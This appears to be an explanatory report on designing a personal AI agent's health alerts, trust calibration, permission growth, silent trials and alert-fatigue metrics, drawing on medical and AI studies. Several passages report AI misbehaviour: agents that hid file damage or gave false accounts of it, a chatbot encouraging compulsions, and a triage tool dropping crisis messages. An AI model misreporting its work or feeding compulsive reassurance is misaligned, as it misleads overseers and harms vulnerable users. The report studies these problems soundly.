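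More explanation doesn't reliably reassure a worried person. *An intervention to reassure patients about test results*, a pilot trial in British chest pain clinics, gave some patients an extra conversation with a nurse about what their results meant. All the patients had already received a pamphlet with the same information, and the conversation did not significantly improve reassurance. An agent therefore can't assume that a follow-up message will undo the fright its first message caused.

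The other assumption is that finding a disease early helps. Svendsen, Diederichsen and colleagues tested this in the LOOP trial (*Implantable loop recorder detection of atrial fibrillation to prevent stroke*, 2021) with 6,004 Danes aged 70 to 90 with at least one other risk factor for stroke. A quarter received an implanted recorder that monitored their heart continuously. If it detected an episode of atrial fibrillation lasting six minutes or more, the team recommended anticoagulants, which prevent blood clots.

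| Over about five years | Recorder | Usual care |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosed with atrial fibrillation | 31.8% | 12.2% |
| Started anticoagulants | 29.7% | 13.1% |
| Stroke or a clot in another artery | 4.5% | 5.6% |
| Major bleeding | 4.3% | 3.5% |

The recorder roughly tripled the rate of diagnosis, but neither the fall in strokes nor the rise in bleeding was statistically significant. The confidence interval for strokes and clots runs from 39 percent fewer to 5 percent more. The trial was large enough to detect a 35 percent reduction, so it could easily have missed a smaller but still important one. The two groups also began to diverge only after two or three years.

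Fitbit's program requires half an hour of irregular rhythm, so it misses short episodes that an implanted recorder can detect. Among its users with confirmed atrial fibrillation, the median length of the longest episode was seven hours. Treating longer episodes may help more, in which case LOOP understates the benefit of a watch alert. But the trial is still a reason not to assume that each extra diagnosis prevents harm, especially in users much younger than 70.

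### Chatbots and repeated reassurance

A chatbot will usually answer the same question again, whereas a friend who hears it five times in an evening will eventually say that they have already answered it. The chatbot's repeated answers could plausibly worsen cyberchondria, the anxiety some people develop from searching for health information online. However, according to *Generative AI, cyberchondria, and digital health inequality*, no direct evidence yet shows that generative AI causes cyberchondria.

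Users' own accounts fit the idea. *Reassurance Robots* (2026) examined online posts about using AI with obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD), in which people repeat checks or rituals to relieve unwanted fears. One person wrote that web searches also reassured them, but that ChatGPT went into specifics and was "so hard to stop." Another user said ChatGPT had stopped answering their reassurance questions, while a third said an AI had encouraged their compulsions. People who post about a problem are not a representative sample, and OCD differs from health anxiety, though reassurance-seeking is common in both.

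The effect of telling someone about signs of illness probably depends on the person. *The Pitfalls of Over-Alignment* (2025) describes a 2016 study in which people with high health anxiety felt worse after checking symptoms online, while people with low health anxiety felt relieved. It also describes two AI search tools whose answers about complications of a medical procedure could have added needlessly to a user's worry. A cautious answer that lists every possible complication can therefore do harm even if each item is true.

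*Generative AI use before medical visits*, a survey in Poland, found that people who trusted AI more were less likely to report that it had increased their anxiety (a correlation of −0.54). Trusting the answers may have reassured people, or people frightened by the answers may have trusted AI less afterwards. The survey measured trust and anxiety at the same time, so its results don't show which explanation is right. Even if trust does calm people, an agent can reassure someone who has good reason to worry about their symptoms.

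### Missed emergencies

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a part of ChatGPT for medical questions, in January 2026. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (2026), Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues tested it that month with 60 written cases, each in 16 versions. It had to recommend staying at home, seeing a doctor within weeks, seeing one within 24 to 48 hours, or going to the emergency department.

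The widely reported finding that ChatGPT Health sent patients to less urgent care than they needed in 52 percent of emergencies comes from only two scenarios, an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis. It underestimated the asthma attack in 28 of 32 responses and the ketoacidosis in 5 of 32. In a separate set of 128 responses about four classic emergencies, including stroke and severe allergic reaction, it missed none. The danger seems to be in conditions that are still getting worse. In the asthma case, ChatGPT Health identified early signs of respiratory failure and still advised waiting, according to Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026).

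The opposite error was more common. When the patient should have stayed at home, ChatGPT Health recommended seeing a doctor in 65 percent of responses. It did so in 95 percent of responses when the case described only symptoms and history, and in 34 percent when the case included measurements such as vital signs and laboratory results. An agent that can see the user's readings might cause fewer needless doctor visits than a chatbot that can't.

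But extra data can draw attention away from something urgent. In one case, a person described suicidal thoughts and a method. ChatGPT Health displayed its crisis message in all 16 versions without measurements and in none of the 16 with them.

OpenAI responded that the study did not reflect how people typically use ChatGPT Health, according to Pulse, a publication for British doctors. In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of the format by giving six other AI models the four versions of the two emergencies that produced the 52 percent. The models underestimated the urgency 17 percent of the time with the original prompt, which required a single-letter answer and barred clarifying questions. They did so 50 percent of the time when the same facts were given in a patient's words and they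 answered in free text.

Every free-text answer scored as a miss had recommended same-day care, which was considered too slow. In 60 percent of the free-text answers, the advice to seek emergency care depended on something the patient still had to check or report. In another experiment with an asthma case, three models chose the emergency department in at most 24 percent of runs when they had to pick a letter, but in every run when they could answer freely. The 52 percent is therefore not a stable rate for AI models in general, and newer models may do better than any of those tested. Fraile Navarro and colleagues did not test ChatGPT Health, so they have not shown that it was safe.

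Conditional advice such as "Go to the emergency department if you can't finish a sentence" is reasonable in a conversation, where the user is reading and can check. A background agent may be writing to someone who is asleep or too ill to reply. It should ask directly whether the person can finish a sentence, set a short deadline and contact the backup person if no answer comes.

The agent can't rely on a model's stated confidence to decide when a case needs help. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026), chatbots rated 96 percent of their decisions about 112 psychiatric cases as high confidence, including all 23 in which they underestimated an emergency.

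### One irregular pulse at two ages

Suppose the watch in our example passes its findings to the agent, which decides whether to tell the user. The section on thresholds assumed that a false alert takes the user's time and does no other harm. A false health alert may also cause fear and unnecessary tests. If *f* is that extra harm, sending the alert is worth

pb − c − (1 − p)f

where *p* is the probability that the alert is correct, *b* the benefit of a correct alert and *c* the cost of reading it. **The agent should send the alert when p > (c + f)/(b + f).** With a benefit of $100 and a reading cost of $2, the threshold is 2 percent if false alerts do no extra harm. If they do $50 of harm, it is 35 percent.

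The value of *p* depends on how common the condition is at the user's age, as the base-rate formula in the first section shows. The calculation below uses 100,000 people of each age and assumes the watch alerts 70 percent of those with undiagnosed atrial fibrillation. The rates are invented, but they produce about as many alerts as the Apple Heart Study reported (0.16 percent of people under 40 and more than 3 percent of those over 65). The false alert rate is higher at 75 because other irregular heartbeats become more common with age.

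| | Age 30 | Age 75 |
|---|---|---|
| People with undiagnosed atrial fibrillation | 50 | 3,000 |
| Correct alerts | 35 | 2,100 |
| False alerts | 100 | 970 |
| Share of alerts that are correct | 26% | 68% |
| Decision at a threshold of 35% | Log it and wait for a second detection | Notify |

The 68 percent includes episodes that end before anyone can confirm them. A later patch confirmed 35 percent among Apple Watch users aged 65 and over, which would put the older user right at the threshold.

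The benefit also differs with age. Doctors estimate stroke risk in atrial fibrillation from a score that gives one point for high blood pressure, one for being at least 65 and another for being at least 75. Our user takes blood pressure tablets, so they would score at least one point at 30 and at least three at 75. An early diagnosis is more likely to lead to treatment for the older person, which strengthens the case for telling them.

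Waiting makes sense for the 30-year-old only if they feel well. If they have mentioned palpitations or dizziness, *p* is higher and the agent should tell them. It should also tell them after a second detection, because repeat detections were right 84 percent of the time in Apple's study and 98 percent in Fitbit's. The figure is probably lower at 30, but it only has to exceed 35 percent to justify telling them.

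A rule that requires repeated readings misses some cases. In the week that people wore the patch, Fitbit's strict rule detected only 68 percent of those with atrial fibrillation, and 22 percent had episodes only while awake, when movement often prevents a clear reading. The agent should never present the absence of an alert as proof of a healthy heart.

### What the message should contain

Apple's alert tells the user that their heart has shown "signs of an irregular rhythm suggestive of atrial fibrillation" and that they should talk to a doctor if they have no diagnosis. It does not mention how often such alerts are wrong or how soon to make the appointment. The agent could send the 75-year-old a fuller message:

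- **Finding:** "Your watch picked up an irregular pulse for about 40 minutes last night while you were resting. This can be a sign of atrial fibrillation, which doctors can treat."
- **Chance of a false alarm:** "In a large study, about one in three people your age who got an alert like this had the condition confirmed in the following weeks."
- **Next step:** "Please phone your doctor this week and ask for an ECG. I have saved the recording for the appointment."
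- **Urgent signs:** "Call the emergency services now if you have chest pain, faint, struggle to breathe, or suddenly have a drooping face, a weak arm or slurred speech."

After a second detection, the 30-year-old would get a similar message suggesting a routine appointment. It should leave out the one-in-three figure, which comes from older people, and explain that a single alert at age 30 is usually false but two are worth checking.

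The message gives one next step because a list of options encourages the user to start researching. The agent should not suggest taking the pulse again every hour, since that would turn the alert into a checking routine. If the user is asleep and the watch shows no sign of an emergency, the agent should wait until morning to send the message. Doctors should review the wording, and the company should test it with people who have health anxiety, because nobody has shown that this format frightens them less.

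### After the message

If the user replies, "Are you sure it isn't a heart attack?", the agent should answer fully once, including which symptoms would change the answer. If the user asks again an hour later, the agent should check whether anything has changed. If nothing has, it can refer to the earlier answer and the appointment without offering another reading or a longer explanation.

ChatGPT did something similar in *Can I Trust My Body?*. It first tried to reassure the researcher, then advised them not to measure again "just to see the reading fall" unless new warning signs appeared, and to follow their doctor's advice on when to measure. This rule resembles the standard therapy for OCD, in which people face a fear without doing the ritual that relieves it. One person's account can't show that a chatbot's version works, and an agent that abruptly refuses to answer could leave a frightened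 person alone with the fear. Users who know they are prone to checking could agree on the limit beforehand, ideally with a therapist or doctor.

The agent can use a remembered worry from March to understand a question in May, but it should not bring up that worry unprompted. Even good news, such as "Your pulse looks fine today, nothing like in March," can restart the cycle of anxiety. Routine readings should go in the log, as an exception to the earlier advice to send a digest on quiet days. A user who is told every morning that their heart is normal may come to depend on the message and panic when it is late.

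People differ in how much they want to know, so the agent should offer a choice when the user first connects the watch, before any reading has frightened them:

- all unusual readings
- only findings that need an appointment
- a summary to share with the doctor before a visit
- urgent signs only

Every option has to include urgent signs, such as a hard fall with no response, or a message in which the user describes chest pain or a plan to harm themselves. These signs should be exempt from the interruption budget, quiet hours, and the limit on repeated reassurance. Doctors should help the company choose these signs.

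The list will produce false alarms for some of the people least able to cope with them, because a panic attack can also cause chest pain and breathlessness. The agent can't safely tell a panic attack from a medical emergency, so it should advise urgent care when such symptoms are new or getting worse. If a doctor has already examined the user and given them a plan for panic attacks, the agent can remind them of it, including which symptoms the doctor said they should still get help for.

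### Wellness features and medical devices

In the United States, what a company says about a feature helps determine whether the FDA regulates it. A product is a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent a disease. Under guidance revised in January 2026, the FDA largely leaves alone low-risk products that only support a healthy lifestyle, such as sleep or exercise trackers. Apple's irregular-pulse alert is a medical device because it is meant to detect signs of atrial fibrillation, and the FDA cleared it after identifying unnecessary medical procedures from false positives as a risk.

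Under the revised guidance, a wellness product may suggest that the user see a professional about an unusual reading, but it may not name a disease or describe the reading as abnormal. A company that wants to avoid regulation has a reason to send messages like "Your readings are outside your usual range. You may wish to consult a professional." Such a message gives the user something to worry about but leaves out the likely cause, the chance of a false alarm and how soon to act. An anxious user will probably search for the missing information. The agent in our example would do better to pass on alerts from an FDA-cleared feature, with context that doctors have approved, than to interpret raw pulse data itself. If it interpreted the data and named a disease, it might need its own FDA clearance.

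## Preventing overtrust as the agent's record improves

The agent in our example may have paid dozens of bills correctly before it sends a message about the user's heart. That record is a good reason to trust it with the next bill, but little reason to trust its interpretation of a pulse. Trust is *calibrated* when a person relies on a system as much as its reliability at that task warrants. Overtrust is relying on it more than that, and undertrust is relying on it less. One user can do both, for example by following the agent's medical suggestions without question while rechecking every calendar entry.

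### Why a reliable agent is hard to supervise

In 1983 Lisanne Bainbridge described an "irony of automation". The more an automated system does, the more its operator's skills and knowledge of the situation fade, which leaves the operator least prepared when the system finally needs help. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) apply this to AI agents and argue that supervising them wears down the abilities that supervision requires. They also warn of a feedback loop, since developers train models on human feedback and careless feedback could reinforce bad behavior. Their paper is a position paper, and much of the evidence it cites comes from other uses of AI, such as writing essays.

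As an agent's record improves, the user may catch a smaller share of its mistakes, but the greater risk is that they trust it with bigger decisions because it handled small ones well. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 payments and gets 5 percent wrong, and the user catches 60 percent of the mistakes. Twenty wrong payments go through. A better agent gets only 0.5 percent wrong, and even if the user now sees mistakes so rarely that they catch just 10 percent, only four or five wrong payments go through. But if the good record persuades the user to hand over payments five times as large, they lose slightly more money than they did with the first agent.

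### How delegation grows

The best data on delegation come from Claude Code. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5 percent of its active command-line users had written a rule that let some shell commands run without approval, and that share was growing by about one percentage point a week. Many of these rules were broader than they look. A rule that allows any Python command allows almost anything, since a Python program can delete files or send data. Anthropic says 48 percent had a rule of this kind or one that allowed every command, but doesn't make clear whether that is 48 percent of all users or only of those with rules. Even if it is only of those with rules, nearly a quarter of active users had given the agent almost unlimited permission. As noted earlier, a quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks off.

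Companies can also increase delegation by changing the default. In October 2026, Anthropic announced that automated review would replace step-by-step approval as the default for new sessions in most Claude apps, not just Claude Code, on its Pro, Max and Team plans.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20 percent of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40 percent. Yet experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns, compared with 5 percent for people with around ten sessions. A turn is the work the agent does between receiving a message and stopping. Anthropic concludes that experienced users still oversee the agent, but switch from approving each action to watching and intervening.

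Experienced users' interruption rate is weak evidence that they catch mistakes. Someone who reviews each action before it runs can refuse a bad one, so they have less need to interrupt. People also interrupt for other reasons. In Anthropic's sample, 32 percent of interruptions supplied corrections or missing technical context, but 17 percent came because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7 percent because the user already had enough help. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which could lead to more interruptions. The study doesn't measure what share of mistakes new or experienced users caught.

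Some of the added trust seems justified. Among Anthropic's staff, the average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled.

Users can't watch a background agent work, so they depend more on it to stop on its own when it is unsure. Claude Code does this to some extent, asking for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Anthropic cautions that Claude Code may still ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong moments. Unlike code, an email to the clinic can't be tested before it is sent.

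Delegating a lot is not necessarily a sign of overtrust. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), an analysis of about 400,000 sessions, found that each instruction from an expert led to about 12 actions by Claude, compared with five for a novice. When a session ran into trouble, 15 percent of experts still reached a verified success, compared with 4 percent of novices. Claude judged users' expertise from the same transcripts, partly by whether they corrected it or it corrected them, so a session that went well may have made its user look more expert, though the pattern is still plausible. Most of the improvement in success came between novice and intermediate level, so a user who knows roughly what their bills should be may get most of the benefit that a financial expert would.

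### How laypeople treat medical advice from AI

People have more trouble knowing how much to trust an answer when they can't judge it themselves. In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (2024, published in NEJM AI in 2025), Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues had GPT-3, an early language model, answer patients' questions from an online health service. Four physicians rated the AI's answers for accuracy. Laypeople then read a mixture of these answers and doctors' answers from the service, without knowing which was which.

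| Source of the answer | Judged valid | Trustworthiness (out of 5) | Would follow the advice (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI, high accuracy | 95% | 4.26 | 4.00 |
| AI, low accuracy | 87% | 4.06 | 3.85 |
| Doctor | 81% | 3.85 | 3.68 |

Readers rated the inaccurate answers about as highly as the doctors' and only slightly below the accurate ones. The "low accuracy" answers weren't all wrong, though, since they included some that most of the physicians had marked "maybe". Readers also found the doctors' answers harder to understand, and some were garbled. The participants only imagined being the patient, and current models make far fewer mistakes. The study is still good evidence that laypeople can't detect an inaccurate medical answer just by reading it.

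Other research found people ignoring correct advice. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people in Britain written medical scenarios and asked them to name possible conditions and choose what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. They randomly assigned each participant to use one of three language models or their usual method, which was mostly web search.

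When the models received the full scenarios directly, they named a relevant condition 94.9 percent of the time and chose the right level of care 56.3 percent of the time. People using the same models named a relevant condition less than 34.5 percent of the time and chose the right level of care less than 44.2 percent of the time. They were no better than the control group at choosing care and worse at naming conditions.

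Some of the gap arose because people left out important symptoms. In 16 of 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the first message gave only part of the necessary information. But the models still mentioned a relevant condition in 66 to 73 percent of conversations, so many participants saw a correct suggestion and did not use it.

This apparent undertrust may have arisen because participants could not tell good suggestions from bad. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and only 34 percent of these were correct. Of the conditions participants finally listed, 38.7 percent were correct, hardly better than if they had picked from the models' suggestions at random. Telling such people to trust the AI more or less would not help much, because they needed a way to see which suggestion fitted their symptoms. The models date from 2024, and newer ones may produce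 better questions and fewer wrong answers.

Knowing that advice comes from AI can also lower trust. In the study by Shekar and colleagues, physicians who did not know the source rated the AI's answers about as highly as the doctors', while physicians who knew rated the AI's lower. The two groups were small and made up of different people, so individual differences may explain some of the gap. *Ethical and Legal Implications of Implementing AI in Gastrointestinal Endoscopy* warns that doctors may become reluctant to use an AI after seeing it make mistakes. One badly chosen appointment could lead our user to dismiss a correct warning about their medicine.

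### Whether people lose skills

Overtrust is more dangerous if people also become worse at doing the task themselves. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor searches the bowel with a camera for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk et al., 2025) studied 19 very experienced doctors at four Polish centers that, in late 2021, began using AI to highlight possible growths. The centers then used the AI on some days and not on others.

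The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before AI was introduced and in the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4 percent (226 of 795) to 22.4 percent (145 of 648), a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The drop remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

A before-and-after comparison can't show that AI caused the drop in detection. Poland suspended its national screening program in January 2022, so the centers took more patients from their waiting lists, and the total number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. The doctors may have been more rushed, but the study has no data on how long they spent looking. The later patients may also have had fewer adenomas. Examinations with AI in the second period found adenomas in 25.3 percent of patients, below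 the original 28.4 percent, although chance could explain that difference. Three months is a short time to lose a skill built over decades, so if AI did cause the drop, doctors may just have paid less attention on days without it.

In a reply with the same title, Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue that once a tool does a task reliably, doctors may reasonably practice it less and put the effort into other parts of the examination. They see a danger only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills doctors need when the AI is unavailable or wrong. In their response, the Polish researchers called their work "hypothesis-generating" and asked for rigorous trials.

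A Norwegian trial has since found no lasting loss of skill. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period of using AI, and counted the examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimeters.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
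|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The inexperienced doctors did better with AI. After adjustment, neither group's results differed significantly between the periods before and after AI use. The trial can't rule out a small loss, especially as three of the inexperienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. Its test also differed slightly from that of the Polish doctors, who were still using AI on other days. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may disappear once the AI is removed.

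Neither study provides much evidence about household tasks, which require less skill but a lot of up-to-date knowledge. After a year without looking at bills, our user may no longer know that electricity usually costs about $120, so a $240 bill won't seem strange. Showing the last few bills in the approval request fixes that problem, but it doesn't help if the user has forgotten which insurer they use or how to reorder a medicine when the agent is down.

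### Stating uncertainty and showing past mistakes

Van de Sande and colleagues recommend interfaces that show how uncertain the AI is, but they did not test one. The benefit depends on whether the stated uncertainty is accurate. The psychiatric triage chatbots in the previous section reported high confidence every time they underestimated an emergency, so displaying their confidence would have made overtrust worse. One participant in Bean and colleagues' study explained a choice by saying "the AI seemed pretty confident".

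Measured results are a better basis for trust than the agent's own statements of confidence. Instead of "I'm fairly sure", the agent could write, "You kept 46 of the last 50 appointments I chose." It should give separate figures for each type of action, so that a good record with newsletters doesn't make its medical suggestions look reliable.

The figures in an agent's record must not depend on the agent's own account of its work. Among the public reports of file damage in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* that recorded how the agent reacted, 68 percent describe an agent that carried on as if nothing had happened, and 11 percent describe one that gave a false account. These percentages don't measure how often agents do this in normal use, but they are a reason for the record to draw on refunds, cancelled bookings, corrections by the user and the bank's own data.

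Showing past mistakes is also only a proposal and could backfire. A user who reads "one mistake in 300 payments" may become careless, while one who reads a vivid description of that mistake may distrust the other 299 payments. A company should test the display with planted mistakes, which the next section covers, and measure whether people check more carefully where the agent is weak.

### Widening permissions one type of action at a time

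A user can start with narrow permissions and extend them as evidence of the agent's reliability accumulates. The more harm a mistake could do, the more evidence the user needs. In the table, the required reliability is 1 − c/h, the rule from the section on thresholds, where c is the cost of a question (again $2) and h is the harm from a mistake. The table shows how many correct actions in a row would establish that reliability with 95 percent confidence, if every action is equally likely to go wrong.

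| Harm from a mistake | Reliability needed | Correct actions in a row |
|---|---|---|
| $5 | 60% | 6 |
| $40 | 95% | 59 |
| $100 | 98% | 149 |
| $1,000 | 99.8% | 1,497 |

With ten bills a month, the agent could qualify to make payments independently with $40 at stake in about six months. To qualify to move clinic appointments, where a mistake costs $100, it would need 149 actions without a mistake, which would take about 25 years at perhaps six moves a year. One mistake along the way would raise the requirement to 236 actions. One person's experience therefore can't justify independence in rare or serious matters. The company would have to combine results from many users and check that they also hold for people with unusual finances or health problems.

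*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* tests part of this approach with files. Its system, YoloFS, lets users adjust access rules while the agent works instead of writing a full policy beforehand, and it holds back the agent's changes until the user accepts them. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as with the usual setup (99 percent) and needed less user input. In eight of 11 tasks with hidden side effects, the agents noticed and undid the damage. The system held the changes from the other three for the user to review.

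These tests show that permissions can grow gradually without disrupting the work, but not that people widen them wisely. YoloFS bases the changes on the user's choices, not on a measured error rate. Its staging method also suits files better than messages or payments, which a user can't take back once they are sent.

Each extension should stay narrow. Claude Code's auto mode ignores rules broad enough to let the agent run any code, such as the Python rule above, and sends the commands they would have allowed to the automated reviewer. A personal agent could likewise refuse to treat ten approved electricity payments as permission to pay all bills.

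### Making permissions expire

An agent's record becomes less informative when circumstances change. A new model may make different mistakes, and a supplier may redesign its bills. Permissions could therefore lapse after a fixed time, a major software update or a serious mistake. This proposal is based on reasoning, not on a trial.

The main weakness of expiring permissions is that each renewal is another approval request. A user with 12 permissions that each last six months has to answer 24 renewal requests a year, and may soon approve them by habit. The agent should combine these requests into one or two reviews and show what it did under each permission, such as "58 bills paid, one wrong, refund received". It can also suggest dropping permissions it hasn't used.

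If the user doesn't answer, the rule should go back to "ask". For the blood pressure tablets, that could leave the user without medicine, so the agent should ask about renewing the permission several weeks before it ends and while there is still a full box at home.

### Keeping some tasks in human hands

Van de Sande and colleagues propose that doctors regularly work with the AI switched off, and that hospitals separately measure performance with and without it. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that employers rotate the people who supervise agents and preserve their skills. Neither group tested its proposals. Yuichi Mori, who worked on both the Polish and the Norwegian colonoscopy studies, told Scientific American, "There is no established solution against deskilling right now."

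Given the mixed evidence, a personal agent's user can limit manual practice to a few tasks, such as going through one bank statement a month and reordering a medicine themselves twice a year. This would keep them familiar with the usual amounts and with how to manage if the agent fails. Practice is less useful for judgments the user was never able to make, such as whether two medicines are safe together. A doctor or pharmacist should continue to make those judgments, however good the agent's record with bills becomes.

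Some decisions should also stay with a person because a single mistake could do too much harm. Anthropic still advises programmers to personally review high-stakes changes to live systems, even though its automated reviewer caught far more planted dangers than people did. For our user, these decisions are the actions on the "never" list, such as sending money to a new payee. They should stay on that list no matter how many electricity bills the agent pays correctly.

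## Testing the policy before release and monitoring it afterwards

A company needs evidence before it lets an agent do more, and it can start collecting that evidence before release. The usual scores for AI agents don't provide this evidence, because an agent can finish every task on a benchmark and still ask its user the wrong questions. Mitchell and colleagues point out that developers mostly measure speed, accuracy and throughput, and treat human oversight as a separate matter.

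### Silent trials

In a silent trial, a system runs on live data and records what it would have done, but its output doesn't influence anyone's decisions. In our example, the company could give the agent read-only access to the user's accounts for four weeks. The user pays bills and books appointments as usual, while the agent logs each event and the response it would have chosen. If the agent logs 140 messages it would have sent, an average of five a day, the company knows before release that the agent would exceed its daily cap of three.

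Hospitals also use silent trials to tune alerts. *Prescription reporting with immediate medication utilization mapping (PRIMUM)* (Seymour, Leas and colleagues, 2016) describes an alert about risky prescriptions for opioids and sedatives that ran silently for two one-month periods. One trigger was an early refill, defined as more than 30 percent of the last prescription remaining. It applied to about 17 percent of prescriptions, many of them routine refills at regular appointments, so the team raised the limit to 50 percent. Another trigger, three recent emergency visits with opioid treatment, applied to only 1.6 percent, so the team lowered it to two visits.

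The alert would have appeared in about 22 percent of the encounters in which a clinician prescribed one of these drugs, so those clinicians may find it burdensome. Seymour and colleagues call the burden low because the alert would have appeared in only 1.3 percent of all encounters.

A silent trial can also expose faults that tests on old data miss. Kwong, Erdman and colleagues (2022), in *The silent trial*, tested a model that used ultrasound images to predict which infants with swollen kidneys would need surgery. Its area under the curve was 0.90 on old images but 0.50, no better than chance, on new patients, because it flagged every kidney. Adjusting for the patients' ages and for which kidney was affected barely helped. The main cause was the file format, since the old images were JPEGs and many of the new ones were PNGs. Saving the new images as JPEGs raised the figure to about 0.85,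 and a retrained model reached 0.91 in a second silent trial.

*From compute to care* describes similar problems with CHARTwatch, an early warning system for hospital patients. During its silent period, the hospital switched to a more sensitive blood test for heart damage, so the developers had to rescale the results. They also found faults in the database connections that supplied medication records and nurses' notes, and stopped using both. A personal agent could fail similarly if, for example, a bank changed how it labels pending payments. Replaying last year's mail is a useful extra test, especially for yearly events such as insurance renewals, but it wouldn't reveal a fault in the current connection to the bank.

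The company also has to decide what happens if the silent system detects an emergency. Before the launch of Sepsis Watch, a sepsis alert, clinical leaders checked 50 high-risk cases three days after the system had flagged them. According to *Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care*, they were told to contact the patient's team if anyone they observed needed immediate action. Our agent should likewise interrupt the user, even while running silently, for the short list of events that are exempt from the interruption budget, such as a suspected fraud in progress.

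*A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* found 75 silent trials published between 2015 and 2025, but no formal guidelines for running them. Nearly all reported technical measures of accuracy, while far fewer checked the output against what was wrong with the patient. The leader of a project to write guidelines wants silent trials to become mandatory for medical AI, according to Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine*.

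### What silence can't reveal

A silent trial can't show whether people would read the messages, believe them or get tired of them, because nobody receives them. It also can't follow a task very far. If the agent would have asked the clinic for an earlier appointment, the trial can't show what the clinic would have offered or what the agent would have done next.

Even a comparison with the user's own decisions needs care, because the user may have been wrong. *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* (Poursoltan, Boussina and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which AI models and hospital staff extracted quality data from records, and nearly half of the disagreements came from human error. If the agent would have questioned a bill that the user paid, someone has to check whether the bill was correct.

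The next step is a small pilot in which people do see the messages. *Agentic AI workflows in anatomic pathology* recommends that AI agents in pathology laboratories start with explicit human approval, limited privileges and a tested fallback. Our agent's pilot could begin the same way, with every action set to "ask" or "never".

Accuracy becomes harder to measure, though, once people act on alerts. Suppose the agent warns that the electricity bill looks too high, the user sends a photo of the meter, and the supplier issues a corrected bill for $120. An automatic check of only the final bill would count the warning as a false alarm. Poursoltan and colleagues describe the same effect in hospitals, where a model can appear to get worse because staff prevented the outcomes it predicted. They prefer randomized comparisons where practical. For low-stakes messages, such as news of a cheaper internet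 plan, the company could send a random half immediately and put the rest in the digest, then compare what users did.

### Measuring alert fatigue

Hospitals have worried about alert fatigue for decades without agreeing on how to measure it. *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support* (Ray, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) examined 22 systematic reviews and found only one with a working definition. That review used the number of alerts as a stand-in for fatigue, which doesn't distinguish a busy but useful system from a tiresome one. Ten of the 22 reviews reported how often clinicians overrode alerts, but only three reported whether the overrides were appropriate.

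Override rates alone don't always show which alerts most need fixing. In an outpatient study cited by Ray and colleagues, drug interaction warnings had the highest rate of inappropriate overrides but not the highest override rate overall. Ray and colleagues argue that fatigue should make people dismiss all types of alert at similar rates. If the rates differ, people may be misjudging one type, and explaining the danger more clearly might help more than sending fewer alerts.

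Approval rates have the same weakness. Suppose two users each get 100 requests, three of them bad. One user refuses only the three bad requests, while the other refuses three good ones and approves all the bad ones. Both have an approval rate of 97%.

Ray and colleagues propose measuring alert fatigue as a statistically significant, sustained fall in the rate of appropriate responses, compared with an established baseline and after accounting for other causes. For our user, the baseline might be the first three months. A fall that lasted for months might count as alert fatigue, unlike one during a single hectic week at work.

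The proposal is hypothetical, and it would detect only a decline in appropriate responses. It would miss someone who was already tired of notifications from other apps and ignored the agent from the first day, so the company should also look at the level of appropriate responses. Someone also has to judge which responses were appropriate. For bills, a reviewer can often tell from what happened later. For a dinner invitation, only the user can say, so the agent could show them a few past decisions each month and ask whether they would decide the same way again.

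### One month of figures

The table gives seven measures for a pilot with 30 users, including the user in our example. All the figures are invented.

| Measure | Formula | Our user | All 30 users |
|---|---|---|---|
| True-alert share | Correct alerts ÷ alerts sent | 13 of 20 (65%) | 378 of 600 (63%) |
| Appropriate response rate | Responses judged right ÷ responses reviewed | 28 of 35 (80%) | 234 of 300 (78%) |
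| Catch rate | Planted mistakes refused ÷ planted mistakes shown | 1 of 1 | 18 of 30 (60%) |
| Missed events | Important events the agent didn't report ÷ all important events | 1 of 14 (7%) | 42 of 420 (10%) |
| Time to respond | Median time from message to response | 50 minutes | 70 minutes |
| Undone actions | Actions the user reversed ÷ actions the agent took alone | 2 of 60 (3%) | 54 of 1,800 (3%) |
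| Complaints about silence | Times a user said the agent should have told them ÷ users | 1 | 21 of 30 (0.7 each) |

Any one of these measures can improve for a bad reason. The agent can raise its true-alert share by reporting only the most obvious problems, but then it misses more events. The share of undone actions falls if the user stops checking what the agent did. A user who refuses everything has a perfect catch rate but a poor appropriate response rate. Users may respond quickly because the questions are clear or because they tap "yes" without reading.

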